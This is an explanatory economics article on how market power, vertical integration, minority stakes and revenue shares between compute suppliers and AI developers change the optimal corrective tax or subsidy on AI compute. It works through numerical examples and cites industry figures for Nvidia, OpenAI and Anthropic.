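# Optimal taxes and subsidies on AI compute when suppliers and developers are integrated

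## Who supplies computing power to AI developers and what a corrective tax does

Compute is the processing capacity that firms use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or operations performed. A government can tax compute to discourage work that puts other people at risk, or subsidise it to get more research and cheaper AI services. Economists call such a charge corrective when it is meant to align private choices with their full cost to society, regardless of the revenue it raises. A positive corrective rate is a tax on each unit of compute, and a negative rate is a subsidy.

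The textbook rate for a corrective tax is easy to state for a competitive market, but the market for AI compute is not very competitive. A handful of firms design the chips and run the data centres, and several of them also own AI developers, hold shares in them or compete with them. These facts all affect the right rate, but economists have mostly studied them separately. Public finance economists study taxes on harm, industrial economists study chains of sellers with market power, and a few recent models cover how AI developers choose between speed and safety.

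### From chips to applications

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. Most GPUs come from Nvidia, an American designer that dominates the chip market. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90% in 2023. That figure is old for this industry and excludes the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres and also rents to others. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for its quarter to October 25, 2026, up 110% in a year. Of this, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, the operators of the largest data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, whose purchases grew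 195% over the year, against 71% for hyperscalers, so Nvidia's customer base is broadening.

Most developers rent computing power instead of buying chips. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* names three hyperscalers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as the main sellers of the advanced cloud computing that AI needs. The brief puts the three largest cloud providers' share of the world market at 74% in 2023, though that market includes ordinary storage and business computing. Entry is expensive. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital equipment in 2025, and the brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

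Model development looks more competitive. The OECD found that between January 2024 and April 2026 the number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and its index of quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Eight developers now offer the best available quality at some price point, up from two developers three years earlier, and few keep that position for more than a few months. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few large firms dominate it, because the cost of entry is so high. Falling prices also don't establish how much market power a developer has, since the cost of producing an answer may have fallen just as fast.

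The last stage of the chain is applications, the chatbots and business tools that customers use. The OECD gives no market shares for this stage, but points to switching costs and the bundling of AI with products that customers already have. Cloud companies also act as retailers here. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made about 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud provider keeps a fee on each sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, citing the company's prospectus).

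The effect of a compute tax on a developer depends on compute's share of its costs, and for Anthropic compute is the largest cost. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. If nothing else had changed, a 10% tax on all of that spending would have cost about 5.5% of revenue.

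### Four kinds of tie

An integrated supplier is a firm that both supplies compute and develops AI models. An independent developer buys its compute from a firm that does not own the developer. Much of the industry now falls between the two, and the ties between suppliers and developers take four main forms.

Google is the clearest case of full ownership, since it designs the TPUs, runs the data centres and develops the Gemini models. When Gemini trains on Google's machines, there is no sale and no market price. A tax on cloud sales would therefore miss this compute, whereas a tax on compute used would cover it. Microsoft has also moved towards integration. At its 2026 Build conference it presented seven in-house models, including a reasoning model it had trained without material from OpenAI, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Amazon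 sells its own Nova models. All three leading clouds are therefore integrated suppliers to some degree, and they also rent capacity to developers of rival models.

The second form is a minority stake combined with a long-term promise to buy. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In the October agreement, Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Press reports put the share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. An April 2026 agreement continues those payments until 2030, subject to a total cap that HotHardware reports as $38 billion, and lets OpenAI use other clouds. Until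 the payments reach the cap, the revenue share acts as a second charge on top of the price of cloud capacity, because OpenAI owes Microsoft part of each extra dollar of sales. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, 2026, more than Microsoft earned from Xbox.

Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own shares in it. When Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, by Lichtenberg's reading of the final prospectus. Amazon also owns notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all. According to the same prospectus, Anthropic has committed to minimum purchases of about $121.3 billion from Google over roughly seven years to July 2033, and $110 billion from Amazon over the ten years to April 2036. It owes Microsoft another $44.9 billion, according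 to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which cites the October version of the filing.

Two details of these contracts matter for a tax. First, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as primarily strategic business partners. Amazon and Google have a claim on Anthropic's profits but can't set its prices or research plans, so the arrangement is much weaker than a merger. Second, Anthropic must pay the promised minimum "regardless of actual usage". Where that minimum exceeds what Anthropic would otherwise spend, a tax on use would be the only additional cost of an extra hour of compute.

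Anthropic writes in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition authorities, studied such partnerships in a January 2025 report. The OECD's infrastructure study summarises the staff's concerns that these deals could affect rivals' access to computing power, make it harder for a developer to change cloud providers, and give the provider sensitive information about the developer's business. The most serious form of the first concern is foreclosure, in which an integrated supplier refuses to serve a rival developer or serves it on worse terms.

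Chip makers have taken up a third form, investing in the firms that buy from them. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months and that its equity investments rose nearly twelvefold within a year. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 funding round alone, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars*. Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) reports that Nvidia's holdings in other companies, customers or not, stood at $109.7 billion by October 25. At Anthropic's listing, Nvidia bought shares in a private sale alongside four other chip companies, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. An investment at the market price gives the seller an interest in the buyer's profits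 and may fund chips that the buyer could not otherwise have afforded, but it does not discount the chips.

Developers have also begun to build their own capacity. Late in 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York, according to Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* describes Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI is pursuing with the software and cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Building removes at most one seller from the chain, because a developer with its own data centre still needs a supplier of chips. Renting under a decade-long contract also differs little from owning. Anthropic's total commitments to buy and lease, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, came to about $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic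 opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to roughly $276 billion, about three tenths of that total, although the figures come from different versions of the filing. Anthropic also has an agreement with SpaceX for GPU capacity in its Colossus 1 and 2 data centres. Anthropic thus still appears to place most of its orders outside the largest clouds, even though two of them are among its shareholders.

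### Pigou's rule

The simplest account of a corrective tax uses four terms. The marginal cost of compute is the supplier's cost of providing one more unit. The markup is the price minus marginal cost. External harm, *h*, is the expected cost that one more unit of compute imposes on third parties, people who neither buy nor sell it. "Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability, so a small chance of a very costly accident can count as much as a minor harm that is certain to happen. Under perfect competition, there are so many sellers that none can move the price, so the price falls to marginal cost and the markup to zero.

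The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the case for corrective taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A buyer compares the benefit of one more unit with its price and ignores the harm to strangers, so people buy too much of a harmful good. Pigou's remedy was a tax that puts the harm into the price. Under perfect competition the right tax per unit equals the marginal external harm:

*t* = *h*

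where *t* is the tax and *h* is the harm from the last unit people buy once the tax is in force. If an activity benefits third parties, as research does when others can build on it, *h* is negative and the same rule calls for a subsidy.

Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 to supply and causes expected harm of 50 cents. Competition brings the price to $2, so people run jobs worth only $2.10 an hour to them, although those jobs cost society $2.50. A tax of 50 cents raises the price to $2.50, which stops the jobs worth less than that and lets the others continue. Much of the rule's appeal to economists is that the government can apply it without knowing who runs which job or how much each is worth. But the government must know the expected harm per chip-hour, *h*, and the harm must be roughly proportional to the number of chip-hours. That is a strong assumption, because the same chip can answer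 a customer's question or help train a dangerous model.

If the seller has market power and charges $3 for the same hour, jobs worth between $2.50 and $3 no longer run, even though each would be worth more than its full cost. The 50-cent tax that corrected the competitive market makes this one worse, because it prevents more of these worthwhile jobs to the extent that the seller passes it on. But if the harm were $2 an hour, the full cost would be $4, so a price of $3 would be too low and some tax would help.

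### The theory of the second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described the general form of this problem in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy works at its best only if several conditions hold at once, including that every price equals the full marginal cost to society. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition must fail, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. It may be better to depart from them too, so that one distortion offsets another. For the same reason, removing one of several distortions may not improve matters. Trade economists had already studied a case of this. Countries that abolish tariffs among themselves but keep them against everyone else can end up buying from a costlier source than before.

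A second-best policy is the best one available when some other distortion cannot be removed. For compute, the markup looks like the distortion that is hard to remove. A government could attack it directly through competition law, and economists would usually prefer that to adjusting a tax around it. But the OECD's infrastructure study found no completed enforcement action directly concerning the AI infrastructure supply chain, and it notes how long such cases take in a fast-moving market. A tax authority that has to set a rate in the meantime must treat the markups as given.

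The theorem alone does not determine the right tax rate. When compute harms third parties and its sellers charge markups, the rate depends on the size of the harm and the markups, and on how buyers respond to price. The calculation is harder when some sellers own, finance or compete with the developers who use the compute. A firm that supplies itself has no reason to charge itself a markup, but it may have strong reasons to charge a rival one. Two developers using identical chips for identical work can therefore face quite different distortions, even though a uniform tax treats them alike.

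## The right tax when the seller has market power

The effect of market power on the tax is easiest to see when one developer sells an AI service and has no rivals. Suppose this developer obtains compute at cost, so the only markup is the one it adds to the price of the service. Each unit of compute it uses puts third parties at some risk. The government can tax or subsidise compute, but it can't set the price of the service.

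### Buchanan's argument

The economist James Buchanan analysed this problem in 1969 for a polluting monopolist. Cropper and Oates (1992) summarise his argument in *Environmental Economics*. It has four premises.

1. A monopolist sells too little. To sell one more unit it must lower its price, and it loses that much on every unit it was already selling. It therefore stops expanding while some buyers would still pay more than an extra unit costs to produce.
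2. The monopolist ignores the harm to third parties, which gives it a reason to sell too much.
3. A tax raises the monopolist's costs, and it responds at least partly by selling less.
4. The authority that sets the tax has no other instrument, so it can't order the monopolist to expand or pay it to do so.

Buchanan concluded that a tax equal to the harm could lower welfare, as it did in the earlier example of the $3 chip-hour, because customers may lose more than third parties gain. He showed only that this is possible. The outcome depends on how large the harm is relative to the shortfall in output, and working it out takes some algebra.

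### The rule for one seller

Let Q be the amount of the service that the developer sells, P(Q) the price at which customers buy that amount, and c the cost of supplying one more unit. Each unit of the service uses one unit of compute, so a tax of t on compute adds t to the cost of each unit sold. An extra unit is worth having as long as customers value it above its full cost, which is c plus the external harm h. The best output, Q*, is therefore the one at which

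P(Q*) = c + h

The developer makes a different comparison. An extra sale brings in the price, but the price has to fall a little to attract the extra customer. If |P'(Q)| is the fall in price per extra unit, the developer loses Q|P'(Q)| on the rest of its sales. It expands until what it gains from one more sale equals its cost including the tax:

P(Q) - Q|P'(Q)| = c + t

The government wants the developer to stop at Q*. Putting Q* into the second equation, replacing P(Q*) with c + h and cancelling c gives the right tax:

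t* = h - Q*|P'(Q*)|

The first term is Pigou's tax, and the second is a discount for market power. If the discount exceeds the harm, the right policy is a subsidy. When customers respond strongly to price, a small price cut is enough to sell more, so |P'| is small and the discount is small too.

Economists usually credit this rule to Barnett's *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly* (1980), though Cropper and Oates also credit work by Dwight Lee from 1975. Barnett's version is more general because the firm can pollute less without selling less. The discount is then the gap between price and marginal cost, multiplied by the output that customers lose for each unit of pollution avoided. Similarly, if a developer responded to a compute tax mainly by writing more efficient code, customers would lose little and the tax should stay close to h.

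### A worked example

Suppose demand is P = 100 - Q and a unit of compute costs 20, with no other costs. Without a tax, the developer sells 40 units at a price of 60, a markup of 40. With a tax it sells 40 - t/2. The best output is 80 - h, and because the price falls by exactly one for each extra unit, the discount is also 80 - h. The rule becomes

t* = 2h - 80

If the harm is 10 per unit, the best output is 70, but the developer sells only 40 without a tax or subsidy. A subsidy of 60 per unit raises output to 70. If the harm is 40, the best output is 40 and the right tax is zero, because the developer's markup already reduces output by as much as a corrective tax would in a competitive market. If the harm is 60, the right tax is 40, which is 20 less than the harm.

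Welfare is the value customers place on the service, minus its production cost and the harm it causes. At h = 10, welfare without any policy is 2,000. The textbook tax of 10 cuts output from 40 to 35 and welfare to 1,837.5, as Buchanan warned. The subsidy of 60 raises welfare to 2,450.

Market power in the oil industry has achieved much of what an emissions tax would. *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (Chen and Karney, 2025) cites two studies by Asker and colleagues of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. The first found that OPEC's market power had reduced welfare by nearly $5 trillion. The second found that the cartel's lower output had also avoided greenhouse gas emissions, a benefit of nearly the same size.

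The right rate for a single seller is a subsidy if the harm is smaller than the seller's current markup, because the seller then produces too little, and a tax if the harm is larger. Asch and Seneca made a related point about the textbook tax in the 1970s, and Walter Misiolek's *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* (1980) extended their work into a formula for the rate.

The size of the rate is much less certain than its sign. A different demand curve, along which a 1% rise in price always cuts sales by 1.5%, can pass through the same starting point of 40 units at a price of 60, so someone who observed only that point could not tell which curve was correct. Yet with this curve the right subsidy at h = 10 is 10 instead of 60, and the right tax at h = 60 is about 7 instead of 40. The developer passes on more of any change in its costs, so a smaller rate has the same effect. The rule also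 has to be applied at the best output, not today's. An official who used the current output of 40 in the original example would arrive at a subsidy of 30 at h = 10, half the right amount.

### Why a large compute subsidy is a poor instrument

A subsidy of 60 on compute that costs 20 would be hard to run. The developer would receive a net 40 for each unit of compute it used, so it could profit by running pointless jobs. This can't happen in the example, where each unit of service needs a fixed amount of compute, but real developers choose how much compute to spend on an answer. If the subsidy were capped at 20, making compute free to the developer, output would rise to 50 and welfare to 2,250, a little over half of the possible gain.

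It would be better to tax the harm in full and separately subsidise the monopolist's output, which is the ideal policy that Cropper and Oates describe. In the example, the government would tax compute at 10 and pay the developer 70 for each unit of service sold. The developer would sell the same 70 units as under the compute subsidy, but it would pay 30 for each unit of compute and have no reason to waste any. Cropper and Oates doubt that an environmental regulator would have the authority or inclination to subsidise monopolists.

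Ino and Matsumura (2020) propose a scheme in which a firm pays tax only on emissions above a target per unit of output. They show that this can reach the ideal outcome even when firms have market power, with the tax rate at Pigou's level. A firm that sells more gets a larger untaxed allowance, which encourages output without a government subsidy. An AI version would need a standard unit of output, which would be hard to define when one answer takes a second of computation and another takes hours.

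Sellers with market power may prefer a policy that produces lower welfare. Chen and Karney simulate an energy sector with a few large firms and compare a plain emission tax with a two-part policy that cuts emissions by the same amount. The two-part policy produces higher welfare, but it lowers the energy firms' profits, while the plain tax raises them.

### Several sellers

Most AI markets have more than one seller. The standard model for this case is Augustin Cournot's, in which each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total. Chen and Karney point out that this model gives the same result as one in which firms first build capacity and then compete on price. They have power plants and refineries in mind, but data centres also fit the description.

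With n equal firms, each firm makes only Q/n of the sales, so a price cut costs it only that share of what it would cost a monopolist. The discount shrinks accordingly:

t* = h - Q*|P'(Q*)|/n

Simpson, in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly* (1995), derives the rule for two identical firms. It has the same form as Barnett's, but the tax is closer to the harm, though still below it. If the firms' costs differ, the right tax can exceed the harm.

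In the running example with h = 10, the right subsidy falls from 60 with one developer to 25 with two and 7.5 with four. With seven developers the right rate is zero, and with more it becomes a tax that approaches 10 as the number of developers grows. The welfare gain from setting the right rate initially falls even faster than the subsidy. Four developers sell 64 units without a subsidy, close to the best output of 70, so the subsidy of 7.5 raises welfare only from 2,432 to 2,450. A government unsure of the harm could reasonably skip a subsidy with so small a gain.

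The formula also takes the number of firms as given, and entry can change the right tax. Suppose each developer must spend 256 before it sells anything, perhaps to train a model, and developers keep entering until none makes a profit. Without a tax, four enter, and their markup of 16 just covers the fixed cost. If we ignore that firms come in whole numbers, the right tax at h = 10 is now 10, the textbook rate. A subsidy would only attract more developers, each spending another 256, without leading the existing ones to produce more.

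The discussion paper *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* finds that, with other demand curves, the right tax under free entry can exceed the harm. It also finds that a licence fee combined with a tax below the harm can do better than a single high tax, because the fee limits entry directly. The right tax on AI compute therefore depends on whether markups are lasting profits or only cover the cost of development. New developers have entered the market for language models.

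### When the textbook tax still helps

In *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, Goel and Hsieh (1997) use a short-run model to show that a corrective tax can still raise welfare under monopoly if the distortion from market power is small. Buchanan's result is therefore not a general case against taxing monopolists, though it is sometimes read as one.

In the running example with one developer, a tax equal to the harm is better than no tax only when the harm exceeds about 53, a third more than the untaxed markup of 40. When the harm is between 40 and 53, a smaller tax would help, but a tax equal to the harm cuts output so much that it is worse than no tax. With four developers, the threshold falls to about 27.

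Cropper and Oates go further and suggest that regulators could often ignore market power. They rely on a 1984 study in which Oates and Diana Strassmann used representative values for polluting industries and found that the gains from lower pollution would typically far exceed the losses from lower output. Simpson reaches a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. The right tax can be above or below the harm, depending on the assumptions about competition, and regulators can rarely tell which assumptions fit a given industry, so Pigou's rate may be the best working rule.

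This advice only partly applies to AI. A factory can often fit a filter and keep producing, so a pollution tax need not cost customers much. A developer can also find ways to use less compute, but if the harm comes from the capabilities that compute makes possible, there is no equivalent of the filter. The harm from a unit of compute is also much harder to measure than the damage from a tonne of sulphur. Simpson's argument assumes that the regulator at least knows the harm. If the regulator doesn't, Pigou's rate is no easier to set than Barnett's.

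### Paying for the subsidy

The analysis so far has assumed that governments can finance subsidies without distorting the economy. In practice, they raise most of their money through taxes that discourage work, saving or investment. The cost of public funds is what society gives up when the government raises one more dollar, and economists often put it above one dollar. Estimates vary with the definition, and most leave out the benefits of redistribution, which is a main reason for having such taxes. Suppose this cost is $1.30.

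At h = 10, the subsidy of 60 on 70 units costs the government 4,200. Raising that money costs society an extra 1,260, almost three times the subsidy's gain of 450. A compute tax now has a second benefit, because each dollar it raises avoids 30 cents of damage from other taxes. Adding 0.3 times the revenue to welfare and maximizing again gives an output of (104 - h)/2.2 and a tax rate of 80 minus twice that output.

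| Harm per unit (h) | Perfect competition | Four developers | One developer | Four developers, public dollar costs $1.30 | One developer, public dollar costs $1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | -7.5 | -60 | 12.9 | -5.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 34.3 | 21.8 |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 48.6 | 40 |

*Right rate per unit of compute in the running example. Negative numbers are subsidies.*

The subsidy for a single developer shrinks from 60 to about 5.5 and raises welfare by only about 8 compared with no policy. If raising a dollar of public money costs more than about $1.38, the right rate becomes a tax, even though the developer already sells too little. At h = 40, the right rate rises from zero to a tax of about 22. At h = 60, it stays at 40, because a tax of 40 already raises as much revenue as any tax on this developer can. With four developers and h = 10, the right rate is a tax of about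 13, which is more than the harm, and much of that tax serves only to raise revenue.

The objection is weaker if the government can recover the money from the developer. The subsidy of 60 would roughly triple the developer's profit, from 1,600 to 4,900. A fixed fee of 4,200 would pay for the whole subsidy and still leave the developer some profit, and because the fee doesn't depend on sales, it wouldn't discourage them. But the government could use the fee to cut other taxes instead, so the subsidy still has a cost. If the government could collect all of the developer's profit through a fee, the best subsidy would be 37.5. To set such a fee, the government would need to know the developer's profit in advance, and most governments would find it hard to defend paying a monopolist 60 per unit first.

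### Monopoly and unemployment

Similar reasoning applies when the harm is job loss rather than an accident or misuse. In the model in *Taxing AI?* (Shim and Koh, 2026), a monopolist supplies AI, firms can use AI in place of workers, and displaced workers need time to find new jobs. The monopolist restricts AI production, which reduces output but also slows displacement.

Shim and Koh calibrate the model and find that removing the monopoly distortion entirely would greatly increase AI production and output, but would also raise unemployment and require much more tax revenue. Their optimal policy therefore sets AI production between the free-market level and the level a social planner would choose. Whether that takes a subsidy or a tax depends on how the monopoly distortion compares with the difficulty of finding new work. Their policy applies to AI production as a whole, so a compute tax would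 match it only if compute use rose and fell in line with the jobs AI displaces.

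## What a merger of supplier and developer does to the right tax

The developer in the running example has so far obtained its compute at cost. Most real developers rent from a cloud company that adds its own markup, so their customers pay two markups, one on the compute and one on the service. Together these cut output below what a single monopolist would sell, a problem economists call double marginalization. A merger of the supplier and the developer can remove one of the two markups. The right tax then changes because the shortfall in output is smaller.

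### How the second markup arises

Economists usually credit the idea to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, traces it to Cournot, who in 1838 imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to makers of brass. If the copper seller raises its price, people buy less brass and the zinc seller loses sales too. Each seller ignores the other's loss, so both charge more than a single owner of the two metals would. Cournot concluded that a merger would benefit both the producers and their customers. A year later the engineer Charles Ellet reached the same result for canals and railways, and calculated that splitting a line between two companies would raise the toll by a third.

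In the running example, demand is still P = 100 - Q and compute still costs 20 a unit to produce. But a separate monopolist now produces the compute and sells it to the developer at a price w.

1. The developer sells (100 - w)/2 units, the output at which one more sale brings in exactly what the extra compute costs.
2. The supplier foresees this. It earns w - 20 on each of those units, and its profit is highest at w = 60.
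3. The developer therefore buys 20 units and charges its customers 80.

A merged firm would treat compute as costing 20, sell 40 units and charge 60. The two firms' combined profit would rise from 1,200 to 1,600, even though customers would pay less.

The calculation assumes that the supplier sets its price first, as Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1897 and as most models of supply chains now assume. If both firms instead choose their markups at the same time, as in Cournot's version, output in the example is 26.7. Linnemer shows that the price is higher when the supplier moves first, unless demand is very convex, meaning roughly that sales drop quickly at first and then ever more slowly as the price rises.

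### The tax rule with two markups

Suppose the government taxes compute at t per unit. The most that the developer will pay for an extra unit, tax included, is the revenue that one more sale brings in. This marginal revenue is

MR(Q) = P(Q) - Q|P'(Q)|

The supplier therefore faces MR(Q) as its demand curve. To sell one more unit it has to lower its own price, and it loses that much on all its other sales. It stops where

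MR(Q) - Q|MR'(Q)| = c + t

The best output Q* is still the one at which P(Q*) = c + h. Substituting this into the supplier's condition gives

t* = h - Q*|P'(Q*)| - Q*|MR'(Q*)|

The second term is the discount for the developer's market power, and the third is the discount for the supplier's. A merger removes the third term and leaves the rule for a single firm. When demand is a straight line, marginal revenue falls twice as fast as price, so the supplier's discount is twice the developer's. The rule is then t* = 4h - 240 for separate firms and, as before, t* = 2h - 80 for a merged firm.

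| Harm per unit (h) | Right rate, separate firms | Right rate, merged firm | Welfare without a tax, separate firms | Welfare without a tax, merged firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | -200 | -60 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| 40 | -80 | 0 | 600 | 800 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 200 | 0 |

*Running example with a monopoly supplier and a monopoly developer. Negative rates are subsidies.*

If the harm h is between 40 and 60, the merger changes the right policy from a subsidy to a tax. At h = 60, the separate firms already restrict output to the best level of 20, so the right tax is zero. Once they merge, they sell twice as much, and the government needs a tax of 40 to bring output back to 20.

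The subsidy of 200 for separate firms is so large because the supplier takes half of any subsidy by raising its price, here from 60 to 160, and the developer keeps half of the rest. Customers get a quarter of the subsidy through a lower price, compared with half when the firms are merged. Bringing output to 70 would cost the government 14,000 with separate firms and 4,200 with a merged firm. If raising a public dollar costs society $1.30, the right subsidy at h = 10 falls to about 31 for the separate firms and 5.5 for the merged firm.

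The size of the change also depends heavily on the shape of demand. With the alternative demand curve from the single-seller case, where a 1% price rise always cuts sales by 1.5%, the right subsidy at h = 10 is 16.7 for separate firms and 10 for a merged one. The merger still raises the right tax rate, but by less than 7 instead of 140.

### When the merger itself raises welfare

Without a tax, the merger adds 20 units of output. Customers value these units at 70 on average and each costs 20 to produce, so the average gain is 50 per unit before counting the harm. The merger therefore raises welfare only if the harm per unit is below 50. With the alternative demand curve, the threshold is about 74, because the uses that the double markup prevents are more valuable.

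Kwoka and Slade (2020) argue in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization* that ending a double markup is not a cost saving, though competition authorities often treat it as one, because the merged firm doesn't use fewer resources to make each unit. A unit of compute costs society 20 both before and after the merger, and the whole gain comes from selling more. This matters when the extra output harms third parties, because a merger that actually lowered costs would have some benefit even if output stayed the same.

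The effect of the merger also depends on the tax already in force. If the government taxes compute at the full harm, both firms face at least the full social cost of each unit, and their markups keep output below the best level. The extra output from the merger then raises welfare, which in the example holds at any harm below 80, the level at which the service stops being worth producing.

A government that sets rates for separate firms needs to revise them when those firms merge. The danger of leaving a rate unchanged is greatest if it was right for the separate firms. In the example, a merger doubles output at any given tax rate. At h = 40, separate firms with a subsidy of 80 produce 40 units, which is the best output, and welfare is 800. If they merge and keep the subsidy, they produce 80 units and welfare falls to zero.

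If the government does revise the rate, output is the same with or without the merger. The only difference is that the merged firm pays a higher tax or receives a smaller subsidy, which improves the public finances. At h = 60 and a cost of public funds of $1.30, welfare under the right tax is about 285 with separate firms and 440 with a merged one. The merger was harmful without a tax, but this tax makes it beneficial by collecting money that would otherwise have gone into a markup.

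### Minority stakes and revenue shares

Full mergers between clouds and leading developers are rarer than partial ownership. Suppose the supplier owns a share s of its only customer's profit but has no say in its decisions, much like Amazon and Google with their non-voting shares in Anthropic. The developer still chooses the output that maximizes its own profit. The supplier has slightly less incentive to raise the price of compute, because it bears part of the loss this causes the developer.

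At output Q the developer's profit is Q² and the supplier earns (80 - 2Q)Q from selling compute. The supplier therefore chooses its price to maximize

(80 - 2Q)Q + sQ²

which gives an output of 40/(2 - s). With no stake this is 20, and with full ownership it is 40. A stake of 27%, the size of Microsoft's holding in OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, gives about 23. The price of compute falls only from 60 to about 54, because the supplier keeps the whole of each extra dollar it charges and bears only 27 cents of each dollar the developer loses.

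The right rate moves from the separate-firm value to the merged-firm value in proportion to the stake:

t* = 4h - 240 + 2s(80 - h)

At h = 10, a 27% stake lowers the right subsidy from 200 to about 162. A tax authority that treated the two firms as merged would set the subsidy at 60, which is much too low. These figures probably overstate the effect of real stakes, because a developer that can switch suppliers already limits what any one of them can charge. OpenAI can use other clouds, and Anthropic buys from several suppliers.

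OpenAI also reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If a supplier lowers its compute price to take account of such income, a revenue share has the same effect on output as an equal share of profit. In the example, a 20% revenue share gives 22.2 units, and adding a 27% stake raises output to about 25. But if the compute price stays at 60, the revenue share is just another charge on the developer, and output falls to 12.5. OpenAI's payments are also capped. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap in any case, an extra sale only brings forward a payment it would have made later, so the revenue share has much less effect on its prices.

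In principle, two independent firms could share all their profits and set prices as if they had merged. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, point out that this is hard to enforce, because an independent firm can divert money or misreport its profit. An owner who controls the firm's assets may be able to prevent this, but a shareholder without votes has less control. Full ownership doesn't guarantee the merged outcome either. As Kwoka and Slade note, the price that one division of a company charges another may differ from marginal cost. If Google's cloud division charged its AI division the market price, and the AI division chose its output based on that price, some of the double markup would remain.

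### Competition at either stage

A double markup requires market power at both stages. If developers compete until their markups disappear, a monopoly supplier in the example sells 40 units, as many as a merged firm, so a merger would add no output. The same is true if cloud companies compete until compute sells at cost, since a monopoly developer then also sells 40 units. In both cases the right rate is 2h - 80 with or without a merger.

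The right tax therefore depends partly on whether AI developers charge a substantial markup. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described competition among developers as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut each other until price equals marginal cost. They cited observers who thought prices barely covered the leading developers' variable costs. On that evidence, developers charged little markup that a merger could have removed.

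The evidence is now two years old. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost twice its spending on compute and infrastructure, so its revenue must have been at least that high relative to the compute cost of serving customers alone. This is consistent with a substantial markup at the developer stage, although Anthropic has other costs of serving customers, including fees to cloud marketplaces.

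Most developers probably lie between the two extremes. If four equal developers buy from one monopoly supplier and compete as in Cournot's model, they sell 32 units in total, so the double markup reduces output by 8 units instead of 20. A supplier that merges with one of the four also sets the price for the other three, and that price can undo part of the gain from merging.

There may also be more than two markups. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies at a markup, the cloud companies add theirs, and the developers add a third. With a monopolist at each stage, output in the example falls to 10. A merger of the cloud company and the developer raises it to 20 but leaves the chip maker's markup in place. At h = 60, the merger moves the right rate from a subsidy of 80 to zero, so a tax of 40 would be too high even though the cloud company and the developer have merged. Google, by contrast, doesn't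 pay Nvidia's markup when it trains on its own TPUs.

| Market structure | Output without a tax | Right rate at h = 10 | Right rate at h = 40 | Right rate at h = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, cloud and developer, all separate monopolists | 10 | -480 | -240 | -80 |
| Monopoly supplier with a 27% stake in a monopoly developer | 23.1 | -162 | -58 | 11 |
| Monopoly supplier, four independent developers | 32 | -95 | -20 | 30 |

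*Other structures in the running example. Negative rates are subsidies.*

The large subsidies at the top of the table are better read as a measure of how far markups restrict output than as amounts a government should pay.

### Developers that can economise on compute

The example also assumes fixed proportions: each unit of the service needs exactly one unit of compute. Kwoka and Slade stress how much the standard result depends on this assumption. A manufacturer facing a high steel price can use aluminium or plastic for some parts. The more easily it can do so, the less output it loses to the supplier's markup and the less a merger can restore. When the mix of inputs can change, the merged firm may even charge a higher final price, and the merger's effect on welfare is ambiguous.

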